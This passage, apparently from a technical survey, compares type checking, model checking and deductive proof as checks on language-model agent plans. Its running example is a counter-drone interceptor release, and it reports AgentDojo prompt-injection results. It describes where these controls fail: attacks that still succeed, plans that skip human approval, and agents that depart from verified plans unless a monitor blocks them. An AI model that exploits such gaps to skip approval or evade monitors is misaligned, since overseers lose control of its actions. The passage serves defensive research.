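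Odersky and colleagues do not aim to catch logical errors, so a plan can meet their definition of safety and still guard the wrong zone. They also leave out timing leaks and any external programs the agent starts. TACIT checks only the code the agent has just submitted. In the tests, agents submitted one piece of code, read its output and then wrote the next, so earlier pieces had already run by the time a later one was checked. If a planner submits the whole task as one piece, TACIT checks the whole plan before any of it runs.

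### LACUNA: the variables in scope as permissions

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, come from the same Swiss university, EPFL, and place the request to the model inside a program. The call `agent[T](task)` asks for code that produces a value of type `T`. When execution reaches the call, the model writes the code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had typed it at that point. The code can use only the variables and functions visible there, which therefore serve as its set of permissions. In the counter-drone case, engineers could write the fixed part themselves:

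```
request_release(track) match
  case Granted(release) => agent[Outcome]("intercept this track")
  case Denied           => agent[Outcome]("record why nothing flew")
```

The variable `release` exists only in the first branch. Whatever the model writes for the second, the compiler will not let it launch.

Scope can also catch defect 4. If the only zone in the program for this order is `NORTH_ZONE`, a plan that names `SOUTH_ZONE` fails because that name does not exist. This works only if the planner cannot build a zone from coordinates and the software takes the right zone from the order.

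LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance remains 100. STELP would have stopped such a program partway through. But LACUNA's guarantee applies to each piece separately. Accepted code can contain further `agent` calls, and if the model cannot fill one of them, the code before it has already run. Nobody can check the whole mission in advance either, because the model writes the code for these calls only when execution reaches them.

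About 400 test programs, some valid and some faulty, all produced the expected result. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6 percent of the code from DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, and each question needed 0.7 retries on average. On τ²-bench, the same model solved 76.0 percent of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". TACIT showed no such loss on two of the same areas with other models, so type checking alone probably does not explain the gap.

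How often the compiler rejects code depends heavily on the model and the task. It rejected 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's code for the retail tasks, which meant about seven rewrites per task. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rate was 3.2 percent in retail and 89 percent in telecommunications.

Zhao and colleagues publish no compile times, but LACUNA uses the same compiler as TACIT, so a single check should take about as long. Every `agent` call also waits for a language model, and Zhao and colleagues describe the current version as a poor fit for tasks that need very fast responses. If a drone were approaching, a model call after the officer's answer would delay the response when there is little time left.

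### Before or during execution

All three systems have been tested on AgentDojo with the same two models. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in each area and how many of the more than 900 attacks in each row succeeded. CaMeL's figures come from its original evaluation.

| Model | System | Banking | Office | Chat | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
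| | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

Neither approach consistently completes more tasks. CaMeL did much better on office and chat tasks with o4-mini but failed almost all travel tasks with Gemini. The only attack that succeeded against TACIT was another quoted hotel review. LACUNA let through slightly more attacks, which is consistent with a weakness Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, that an attacker who influences the model can misuse any capability the task legitimately needs. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly engineers set the scope.

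The number of completed tasks seems to depend more on the policy than on when the software enforces it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, also use a compiler to check agents' Haskell programs before they run. Garby and colleagues report that this system completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Many of the tasks require the flow of untrusted data that the policies are meant to stop.

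The approaches differ more in what they can check. A type checker covers every branch, including those that a given run does not take, and it rejects defects 1 and 2 before the plan reads the radar. At 20 metres per second, the drone comes 20 metres closer during a one-second compilation, and closer still while the planner rewrites the plan. CaMeL checks only the branch that runs and may refuse the launch after the officer has spent half a minute deciding. But its policies can use actual values that no type checker has in advance, such as T17's latest position, the age of the release or the number of interceptors in stock.

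Engineers can combine compiler checks with run-time checks, which Odersky and colleagues suggest adding to the library that supplies the capabilities. The compiler could then require a `Release` and a `RadarPosition` for any call to `send_interceptor`, and the function could confirm at launch that the release is unused and unexpired and that the drone is still in the zone. Defect 5, the mislabelled civil aircraft, would pass both stages, because the position does come from the radar and the officer did grant the release.

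## Model checking, complete and bounded

A type checker can enforce the release rule only after engineers have rewritten the launch tool to require a `Release`. Model checking keeps the rules separate from the tools, so staff can add a rule without changing the tools. They write each rule as a formula, and the model checker searches every execution of the plan for one that breaks the rule.

### The plan as a finite state machine

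The search runs on a finite state machine, which consists of states and the steps between them. A state records which line of the plan is running and any facts that the rules mention. The release rule needs one such fact, `granted`. It starts as false and becomes true when line 7 finds that the officer has granted the release. The counter-drone plan then becomes:

```
start -> 1 -> 2 -> 3 -> 4 -> 5
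5 -> 6         the test passes
5 -> 10        the test fails
6 -> 7
7 -> 8         answer is "granted": set granted = TRUE
7 -> 10        any other answer
8 -> 9 -> 10 -> done
```

Twelve positions and one true-or-false fact allow at most 24 states, and the plan can reach 14 of them. The checker begins at `start`, lists the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, skipping any state it has already seen. When it finds no new states, it has covered every execution.

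Checking states instead of paths can save a lot of work. A plan with 20 two-way branches in a row has over a million paths, but if no branch sets a fact that a later rule needs, the machine has only about 60 states. If every branch sets one, the number of states grows as fast as the number of paths. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and it is the main limit on model checking.

### Temporal logic and the counterexample for defect 1

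The formulas use computation tree logic (CTL), which adds a few two-letter operators to ordinary logic. The first letter shows whether a statement concerns all executions (A) or at least one (E), and the second shows when it must hold.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | p holds at every step of every execution |
| AF p | every execution reaches a step where p holds |
| EF p | at least one execution reaches a step where p holds |
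| AX p | p holds at the next step, whichever step comes next |
| A[p U q] | on every execution, p holds until q becomes true, and q does become true |

"No interceptor before release" is a rule about every step:

```
AG( call_send_interceptor -> granted )
```

The correct plan launches only in line 8 and reaches that line only with `granted` true, so it passes. Defect 1 adds a test of the drone's distance after line 5, with a launch behind it. The checker reaches that launch and returns the path:

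```
start                                       granted = FALSE
line 1     read_radar("T17")                granted = FALSE
line 2     read_report("T17")               granted = FALSE
line 3     classify(report)                 granted = FALSE
line 4     outcome = "nothing sent"         granted = FALSE
line 5     drone in northern zone: yes      granted = FALSE
shortcut   track.distance < 500: yes        granted = FALSE
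launch     send_interceptor                 granted = FALSE   rule broken
```

Such a path is called a counterexample. It shows which two tests must succeed for the unauthorised launch to happen. The model checker finds it without anyone having to think of simulating a close drone.

To exclude a plan that never launches, staff can add `EF call_send_interceptor`, which requires that a launch be possible.

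For approval rules, a simpler search can be enough. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) deletes every human-approval step from the graph of an agent's workflow and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. With defect 1, the launch on the shortcut would still be reachable. The test took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. *Agentproof* works on workflows that developers draw up before deployment, but a plan with branches can be turned into the same kind of graph.

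### CaMeLoT: from restricted Python to a model checker

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, automatically builds the state machine from the Python plans that CaMeL's planner writes. It parses the plan and turns each tool call, assignment, conditional and loop into a small piece of the machine. A tool call becomes one state, and the step into that state records the call so that rules can refer to it later. A conditional becomes a state with two exits and another state where the branches rejoin. CaMeLoT also looks up each tool's signature, because the planner can pass the same arguments by position or by name.

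Every value carries one of four labels. From most to least trusted, they mark constants in the plan, values from the user's request, outputs of untrusted tools, and answers from the quarantined model. If a tool receives a value with one of the last two labels, the machine marks that argument as tainted. When the right label depends on facts that are unknown before the plan runs, CaMeLoT treats the value as tainted. For example, a calendar event's description may be trustworthy only if the user wrote it.

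CaMeLoT drops the conditions of branches and loops. Either branch may run, and a loop may repeat or end after each round, which keeps the machine finite however long the list is. CaMeLoT then passes the machine and the rules that concern the plan's tools to nuXmv, an existing model checker. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample. For the plan that messages Bob, the counterexample ends in a state where the plan calls `send_direct_message` with a tainted recipient. CaMeLoT describes the counterexample in plain English, names the broken rule and prompts the planner for a repaired plan. It repeats this until a plan passes or the permitted attempts run out.

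Three formulas would catch the first three defects in the counter-drone plan:

```
AG( call_send_interceptor -> request_release_called )                # defect 1
AG( call_send_interceptor -> !position_tainted )                     # defect 2
AG( call_send_interceptor -> AX AG !call_send_interceptor )          # defect 3
```

The first formula must use "requested" instead of "granted" because CaMeLoT drops the test in line 7. The labels track only how values are computed from other values, so the second formula accepts a plan that uses the report to choose between two fixed positions. The third formula forbids a second launch. It catches the loop in defect 3 because that loop may repeat, but it also rejects a loop whose guard always stops it after one launch.

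Dropping the conditions can cause only false alarms for a rule about every execution, but it can cause missed violations for an EF rule. For example, if a plan's only launch is inside `if 1 == 2`, CaMeLoT's machine can still reach it, so the plan passes `EF call_send_interceptor` even though it never launches anything.

Loops cause a further problem for liveness rules. If a plan has a loop before its log entry, the machine includes an execution that repeats the loop forever, so `AF call_log` fails unless the checker assumes that loops end. Plans in the restricted language end if their tools return, so staff can instead write `AG( done -> log_called )`, which requires that no execution finishes without a log entry.

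### CaMeLoT compared with CaMeL

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested how many of CaMeL's run-time policies they could check in advance. For the AgentDojo tools that change something, they could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies as formulas, including all those for banking and travel. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

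They then ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT alone passed nine, mostly because CaMeL blocked them based on run-time facts. CaMeL alone passed the remaining seven, six of which were workplace tasks. CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's labels for 13 of the 14 tools in those tasks, so excess taint is a likely reason it blocked the six plans.

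The formulas reproduced most of CaMeL's decisions, with 59 agreements, but agreement does not mean those decisions were right. The test contained no attacks, so all 17 plans that both systems blocked came from ordinary requests.

### Planted faults in a network-defence workflow

The second experiment tested rules that CaMeL cannot express naturally. In a simulated security centre, an agent investigates an alert, confirms which computer it concerns, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the computer and resolves the ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules and altered one safe plan to make an unsafe variant for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one, in which the plan blocks a network address that came from the quarantined model.

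The researchers wrote each faulty plan to break a rule that the checker already had, so the perfect score shows that the formulas work, but not what share of real faults they would catch. In a smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four faulty plans in response to requests designed to produce them. In one request, the user says that time is short and tells the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught all four plans, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

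Two of the seven rules would cause problems outside the experiment. One requires every execution to isolate the computer. The safe plan passes because it never checks the reply to its approval request, but a plan that stopped after a refusal would break the rule. In the counter-drone case, the equivalent rule would require a launch even if the officer refused. The other rule forbids isolating the computer in the step right after scanning attachments. A planner could satisfy it by putting a meaningless assignment between the two calls.

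Nikolaou and colleagues give no verification times. They say only that checking a plan of realistic size costs far less than running the workflow.

### Changes in the world and several plans at once

CaMeLoT's machine contains the plan but not the world around it. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) combines the plan with a model of its surroundings. Its rule forbids a robot to drive in the step after it sees a pedestrian, and its model of the street lets pedestrians appear or leave at any step. One plan from GPT-4o-mini stops for a pedestrian and then drives on without looking again. In the counterexample, a second pedestrian arrives after the stop, a case that a road test could easily miss.

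If the counter-drone machine let T17 move at any step, the checker would find an execution in which the drone leaves the northern zone while the officer is deciding. The original plan satisfies a rule about the drone's actual position only if the checker assumes that the reading from line 1 stays valid.

Running several plans at once allows many more executions. Two copies of the counter-drone plan, each running ten lines, can interleave in 184,756 orders. The combined machine has at most 14 × 14 = 196 states, not counting shared facts such as the number of interceptors in stock, which increase that figure. One possible fault is that both plans read that one interceptor is left and both try to launch it.

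In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such searches grow. A language model wrote coordination rules for three to seven agents that share resources and, in most tasks, send one another messages. TLC, a model checker for concurrent systems, then explored every order of their steps, with limits on how many messages could wait in each queue. The 48 tasks ranged from 30 reachable states to 7.7 million. The median check took less than a second, and none took more than a minute.

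Agents with verified rules still got stuck in 14.1 percent of runs, compared with 31.1 percent for agents with unverified rules. The agents received the rules as text in their prompts and did not always follow the steps in order. CaMeLoT avoids this problem because CaMeL's interpreter runs the same plan that nuXmv has checked.

These results suggest that a complete search can easily check a ten-line plan. According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems for agents handle 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies shows model checking on tasks that may involve hundreds.

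### Bounded model checking and defect 3

A complete search becomes difficult when the facts include numbers, because every value of a 64-bit counter can be a separate state. Bounded model checking, introduced in 1999, looks only at executions of up to k steps and describes them all in one formula:

```
start(s0) ∧ step(s0, s1) ∧ ... ∧ step(s(k-1), sk)
          ∧ ( ¬P(s0) ∨ ¬P(s1) ∨ ... ∨ ¬P(sk) )
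```

The first part requires that `s0` is a start state and that each state follows from the one before. The second requires that the rule P fails in at least one of these states. A solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample. If none exist, no execution of up to k steps breaks the rule.

For programs with loops, the bound usually counts rounds of the loop. Suppose again that the officer has released two interceptors and the plan launches at each of the `n` positions stored by the radar. With a bound of two rounds, the solver receives:

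```
n >= 0
launched1 = 1 if n >= 1 else 0
launched2 = launched1 + (1 if n >= 2 else 0)
launched1 > 2  or  launched2 > 2
```

No value of `n` satisfies all four lines, because two rounds cannot launch three interceptors. The faulty plan passes. With a third round, the last line changes and one line is new:

```
launched3 = launched2 + (1 if n >= 3 else 0)
launched1 > 2  or  launched2 > 2  or  launched3 > 2
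```

Now `n = 3` is a solution. The counterexample is a track with three stored positions and three launches.

The formula keeps the conditions that CaMeLoT drops, so the solver does not raise a false alarm when a guard stops the loop after two launches, and it can find defect 4 if the specification names the northern zone.

### When a bound gives a full proof

The checker can avoid the wrong acceptance at two rounds by adding an unwinding assertion, which states that the loop never needs more rounds than the bound allows. At two rounds the assertion fails, because the list may have more than two entries, and the checker reports that the bound is too small. If the radar never stores more than ten positions, the assertion holds at a bound of ten rounds, and a plan that passes has a full proof. The method therefore suits a planning language that allows loops only over lists of limited length.

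The bound that turns a limited search of a state machine into a proof is called the completeness threshold, and it depends on the rule being checked. For `AG p`, the search need only reach the diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between any two states. For `AF p`, it must reach the length of the longest path that visits no state twice, according to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024). For the correct counter-drone plan, both numbers are 11, the number of steps from `start` through all ten lines to `done`. For larger systems, the threshold can be too high to search in practice. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives an obvious upper limit that grows exponentially with the number of bits in a state.

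K-induction can prove that a rule holds for loops of any length. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes its use in the bounded model checker of the same name, which Cordeiro leads. The base case checks the first k rounds of the loop, as before. The inductive step assumes the rule has held for k rounds in a row, starting from any state, and tests whether the next round can break it.

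Suppose the loop in defect 3 has the guard `if launched == 2: break`. Interval analysis can raise a false alarm after widening, but the inductive step succeeds at k = 1. If `launched` is at most 2 and the guard has not stopped the loop, `launched` is at most 1, so another launch brings it to at most 2.

A plan that counts its launches in a variable and stops with the guard `if sent >= 2: break` is harder to verify. At k = 1, the inductive step allows a state with `sent = 0` and `launched = 2`, from which the plan would launch a third interceptor. The real plan never reaches that state. If interval analysis adds that `sent` is never negative, the step succeeds at k = 3, because after two launches in a row `sent` is at least 2 and the guard prevents a third. ESBMC combines k-induction with interval analysis in this way, which increased the number of programs it could prove correct by up to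 7 percent. It can also use facts suggested by a language model, after checking them with the solver.

### Bounded checks in practice

*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 2,005 checks from 24 open-source projects that use the bounded model checkers CBMC, for C, and Kani, for Rust. Each check has a harness, a short program that sets up the inputs, calls the code under test and usually states what must hold. The median harness has seven lines, though the code it calls is often longer.

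Within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, 1,896 of the checks finished, and another 52 finished under higher limits. The median time was 0.62 seconds. Among the checks that finished, analysis and solving took at most one second in 64 percent and at most a minute in 97 percent. Many of the unfinished checks involved unbounded loops, recursion or buffers of unknown size.

Code length is a poor predictor of how long a check takes. Checks that covered similar amounts of code differed in running time by a factor of up to 10,000. Kolyakov and colleagues' fitted curve for CBMC gives about 0.06 seconds for ten lines, but only 23 percent of their test predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time.

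The evidence on Python is more relevant to the counter-drone plan, but there is less of it. Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues (2024), in *ESBMC-Python*, checked 85 small programs in about 30 milliseconds each and got every result right. They had written each program to exercise one language feature. To check an agent's plan this way, engineers would also have to replace each tool with a model of what it can return. For example, the model of `request_release` could return either answer, and the solver would consider both. All these measurements come from civilian software, but they suggest that most plans of this size could be checked in well under a second.

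More than half of the checks in the 24 projects set an explicit loop bound, and the median of the largest bounds was two. At that bound, the check misses defect 3 unless the unwinding assertion is on. All 24 projects used these assertions, and two checks failed only because of them.

Errors in the specifications were harder to notice. Kolyakov and colleagues found 35 harnesses with such errors, and 34 of them still passed. In one project, a check was meant to separate ordinary addresses from two special ones, A and B. Its condition was "differs from A or differs from B", which is true of every address, so the check for ordinary addresses covered no inputs. A check on the counter-drone plan that assumed a distance of at least 500 metres would also accept defect 1, because the shortcut would never run.

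Kolyakov and colleagues suggest mutation testing as one remedy, planting faults in a program to see whether the check detects them. Staff could test standing rules this way long before any order arrives, by running each new formula on a set of plans with known defects.

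## Proving a plan against the contracts of its tools

CaMeLoT checks the order of a plan's calls but drops the conditions and values that determine which calls happen. Deductive verification keeps both. The checker goes through the plan from the first line, collecting the facts that must hold at each point, and a solver tests whether those facts guarantee the next tool's precondition. One proof covers every value the tools may return, while a search of individual states can need a separate state for each value.

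*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q finishes. If the result of one step is the starting condition of the next, the two proofs combine into a proof of both steps. A tool contract is a claim of this kind, with the precondition as P, the call as Q and the postcondition as R. The claim still holds if Q never finishes, so a tool that never returns does not break its contract.

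### The condition for launching an interceptor

Suppose engineers write the following contracts, in which `allowed` is the number of released launches that remain unused:

```
request_release(track)
    ensures   "granted"          ->  allowed == 1 and stock >= 1
              any other answer   ->  allowed == 0

send_interceptor(position, number)
    requires  number <= allowed and number <= stock
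    ensures   allowed and stock each fall by number
```

After line 6 of the counter-drone plan, the checker adds the postcondition of `request_release` to the known facts. Inside the branch in line 7, it adds that the answer was "granted". Before line 8, it has to prove the precondition of `send_interceptor`. For a call to tool a with arguments v, at point s and behind a test g, the condition is:

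```
Σ(s) ∧ g  ⇒  P_a(v)
```

Σ(s) stands for everything known at s, and P_a is the tool's precondition. A formula like this is called a verification condition. For line 8 it becomes:

```
(release == "granted" -> allowed == 1 and stock >= 1)      Σ(s)
and release == "granted"                                   g
    =>  1 <= allowed and 1 <= stock                        P_a(v)
```

As in bounded model checking, the solver looks for a counterexample, which here means values that make the first two lines true and the third false. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how a solver divides this work. One part tries combinations of true and false for the individual statements, and other parts reject combinations that break the rules of arithmetic or equality. In this example, the answer "granted" forces `allowed` to be 1 and `stock` to be at least 1, so no counterexample exists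 and the launch is safe under the contracts.

If engineers leave the stock out of the release contract, the solver finds a case with `allowed = 1` and `stock = 0`, in which the officer has released an interceptor but none is in stock. The planner could add a branch that checks the stock first, but another plan might take the last interceptor between the check and the launch. It would be safer for the release tool to reserve an interceptor and for its contract to guarantee the reservation.

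With defect 1, the shortcut reaches the launch while `allowed` is still 0, so the proof fails. The proof also fails with defect 4 if staff add the order's zone to the precondition, as `inside(position, NORTH_ZONE)`. The correct plan passes because line 5 tests exactly that condition. The proof doesn't depend on the zone's shape, so a slanting border, which can cause false alarms in interval analysis, doesn't affect it.

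### Loops and invariants

A loop can run any number of times, so the checker cannot just carry facts from line to line. Hoare's rule for loops requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and that every round preserves. The earlier loop counts its launches in `sent`, starting from 0, and stops with the guard `if sent >= 2: break`. If the officer has released two interceptors, the invariant `allowed + sent == 2` is true at the start. Each round lowers `allowed` by one and raises `sent` by one, so the sum stays at 2. At the launch, `sent` is at most 1, so `allowed` is at least 1. The same argument works for the stock if two interceptors are reserved. Without the guard, a third launch would violate the precondition, so no invariant could complete the proof.

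In an example from Shah and colleagues, a loop finds a number at least as large as every entry in a list. Verus, a verifier for Rust, cannot prove even this loop correct until the developer adds an invariant. A planner would have to write an invariant for each loop, unless the planning language banned loops.

### When the solver gives no answer

Given enough time and memory, a model checker always finishes its search of a finite machine, but a solver may stop without an answer even on a short formula. The documentation for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, warns that multiplying two variables leads to formulas that no algorithm can always decide. Dafny's solver, Z3, uses heuristics on these formulas and often fails to decide them. Checking a circular zone around a base leads to such a formula if the plan squares the drone's coordinates to calculate the distance. Engineers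 can avoid this by moving the calculation into a tool that returns the distance as a number.

Statements about "every" or "some" item can also make the solver time out. Irrelevant facts make the search harder, and Verus adds many general facts about lists and other standard constructs. The full query for one step of the list example is about 6,000 lines long.

Small changes to a solver query can affect the result even when they don't change its meaning. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of the statements in queries and ran 60,000 variants with a 20-minute limit. They called a query unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished some variants but not others. In random samples, 0 to 9 percent of queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source.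 Among difficult queries from bounded model checking, 29 percent were unstable with Z3. None of the samples came from agents' plans, and short plans should produce easier queries. Still, a good plan could fail the check because the planner listed two facts in a different order.

Shah and colleagues found that Z3 solved 98.0 percent of 11,674 queries from Dafny projects within 60 seconds. But developers had already verified all of those projects with Z3, and would have rewritten any query it could not solve. No developer is available to rewrite a plan while a drone approaches, so the planner has to rewrite it using the error message.

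A checker that treats a timeout as a rejection stays sound as long as the solver has no bugs. Z3 has more than 500,000 lines of code, researchers have found bugs in solvers, and program verifiers do not check the solvers' proofs. Shah and colleagues built a solver of 13,612 lines that produces a proof whenever it reports that no values fit. A separate program confirmed all of these proofs except one, which timed out. The small solver handled 73.7 percent of the Dafny queries, compared with 66.5 percent for Z3 when it also had to produce proofs. A military checker could require such proofs, but it would reject more good plans.

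### Soteria's plans and its three checks

*Soteria*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Princeton University and the company Snowflake, applies deductive verification to the plans of language model agents. The planner writes a plan as a set of states joined by guarded transitions. Each transition can have a test, calls at most one tool, and then jumps to another state. Part of the counter-drone plan would look like this:

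```
@state
def ASK():
    answer = call(request_release, track)
    goto(DECIDE)

@state
def DECIDE():
    if answer == "granted":
        goto(LAUNCH)
    else:
        goto(LOG)
```

Soteria rejects any plan in which a jump leads back to an earlier state. It therefore never needs an invariant, but the planner cannot write "ask again until the officer answers". The language does have a `for_each` action, which repeats one action for the items in a list.

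Soteria turns each plan into a Dafny program and checks three things. First, it checks that every tool call satisfies its contract, using the condition already worked out for the launch. A Soteria contract covers only the inputs and outputs of a single call, so rules that link calls count as policy.

The second check is progress. At every state, the known facts must imply that at least one transition can fire:

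```
Σ(s)  ⇒  g1 ∨ g2 ∨ ... ∨ gn
```

Suppose the planner wrote one branch for "granted" and one for "denied", but the release tool can also return "no reply". The solver finds this third answer, and Soteria rejects the plan because it could get stuck waiting in `DECIDE`. Soteria also rejects states that no execution can reach, so it catches a launch behind `if 1 == 2`, which CaMeLoT's machine treats as possible.

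The third check covers policy. Soteria adds a log of the plan's calls to the Dafny program, with the time order, inputs and result of each call. The log exists only for the proof. The release rule then reads:

```
∀ c : send_interceptor.  ∃ r : request_release.
      r ≺ c  ∧  r.result = "granted"
```

The rule requires every launch c to follow a release request r that the officer granted. It catches defect 1 and, unlike CaMeLoT's version, also catches a plan that requests release and then launches regardless of the answer. It would not catch defect 3, because every launch in the loop follows the same granted request. Staff need a second rule that forbids any launch that follows another launch. If the planner uses `for_each`, the second rule works only if the log gets a separate entry for each launch. *Soteria* describes the log for ordinary calls but does not specify how the log handles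 `for_each`.

For defect 2, Soteria records which tools' results went into each variable. A rule that the launch position must derive from `read_radar` rejects a position that comes only from `position_from`. But the rule would accept an average of the radar position and the report's position, because the radar contributed to it. Banning `position_from` as a source would only partly fix this. Soteria starts a new record whenever a tool returns a value, so if another tool rounded the report's coordinates, the record for the result would list only the rounding tool. Unlike SPA, Soteria also doesn't track influence through branches.

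The proof depends on the contracts being true, which no proof about the plan can establish. Soteria also lets a plan ask a language model a question and state conditions that the answer must meet. The proof assumes that the answer meets them, and software checks this during execution. For `classify`, the conditions could limit the answer to the three permitted words but could not guarantee the right one.

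### Sub-plans that engineers verify in advance

Hoare suggested reusing the proof of a subroutine in the proof of any program that calls it. Soteria does this with sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking. Each sub-plan has its own contract, and the planner calls it like a tool. The proof of the larger plan uses only that contract.

The developers tested this on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries. Each planning turn required a plan, so the figures are per turn, not per task.

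| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of states in a plan | 11 | 8 |
| Plans verified on the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Plans verified within the retry limit | 38 of 60 | 65 of 68 |

With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors, which the planner can usually fix. Without sub-plans, plans tended to break policy, and the planner had to redesign them.

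For the counter-drone task, engineers could write a sub-plan that requests a release, tests the answer and launches one interceptor. If the planner could launch only through this sub-plan, it could not produce defect 1. It could still call the sub-plan twice and launch two interceptors. Each call would satisfy a limit of one launch, and the proof of the larger plan would not account for the second launch unless the sub-plan's contract mentioned launches.

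### Who follows the verified plan

A language model carries out the plan in Soteria, whereas CaMeL uses an ordinary interpreter. The model receives the remaining steps as a flowchart and may call other tools. If the planner uses up its retries, Soteria runs the best partly verified plan. A runtime monitor therefore checks every proposed call against the contracts and policies and blocks any that would break them. After a block, the model can use the flowchart to find another way to finish the task. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the whole task, because the proof relied on a false contract.

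A strict mode for high-stakes work runs only fully verified plans and allows only the tool calls in them. In one example, a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another. The strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan doesn't include it, while the normal mode allows it. A weapon would need the strict mode, but the published results come from the normal one.

The developers ran four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. They compared Soteria with the same models without protection, with a second model as judge, and with two runtime monitors. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it and breaks no written specification. The table shows percentages for the best alternative, then Soteria. The last column compares the unprotected model with Soteria, ignoring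 violations.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon | Toolathlon, completion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 | 14.0 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 | 16.3 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 | 30.2 → 18.6 |

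Soteria had no violations with any model. No rival exceeded 93 percent conformance, the share of tasks without a violation. On Toolathlon, however, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Without protection, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, five of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed eight, all without a violation.

As with Concordat, the perfect conformance was to be expected, because the monitor and the scoring apply the same rules. A breakdown of the airline results shows how much each part contributed:

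| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 64% | 34% | 58% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Each task is worth two points, so verification prevented violations in three more tasks for GPT and one more for Gemini. Even with verified sub-plans, Gemini conformed no more often than it did with no plan. The full result depends on the monitor. These figures show that a proof about a plan gives weak protection if a language model can depart from the plan, or if the proof was never completed. They provide little evidence about verified plans that an interpreter runs exactly as written.

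The plan helped mainly by guiding the model. With Soteria, Opus made the required change in every retail task that needed one. Without protection, it did so in only 57 percent of them, and it often passed the customer to a human after finding all the necessary information.

The gains in success also varied with the number of retries. Soteria succeeded on an average of 50.8 percent of the airline tasks over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries. AgentSpec, one of the runtime monitors, averaged 48.0 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria allowed none.

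### The work of writing specifications

The three benchmarks needed 24, 33 and 41 specifications. A language model drafted them from the policy documents, and the developers went through each policy clause by clause and added what was missing. This took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the drafts. Each benchmark used the same specifications for all its tasks.

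The clause-by-clause review missed some errors. When the developers audited the results, they corrected specifications that misstated the policy and added missing ones. At least one published formula still looks too loose. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay the cancellation rate for a delay and still count as fully conforming.

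A few hours of work is reasonable for standing military policy, though rules of engagement would probably take longer. The specifications contain nothing from the individual request, so Soteria would accept defect 4 unless somebody added the northern zone to them.

### Planning time and solver time

In the airline tests, the planner's median time per turn ranged from 0.42 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash to 2.67 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6. The 99th percentile ranged from 4.67 seconds with Gemini to 7.95 seconds with GPT-5.4-mini.

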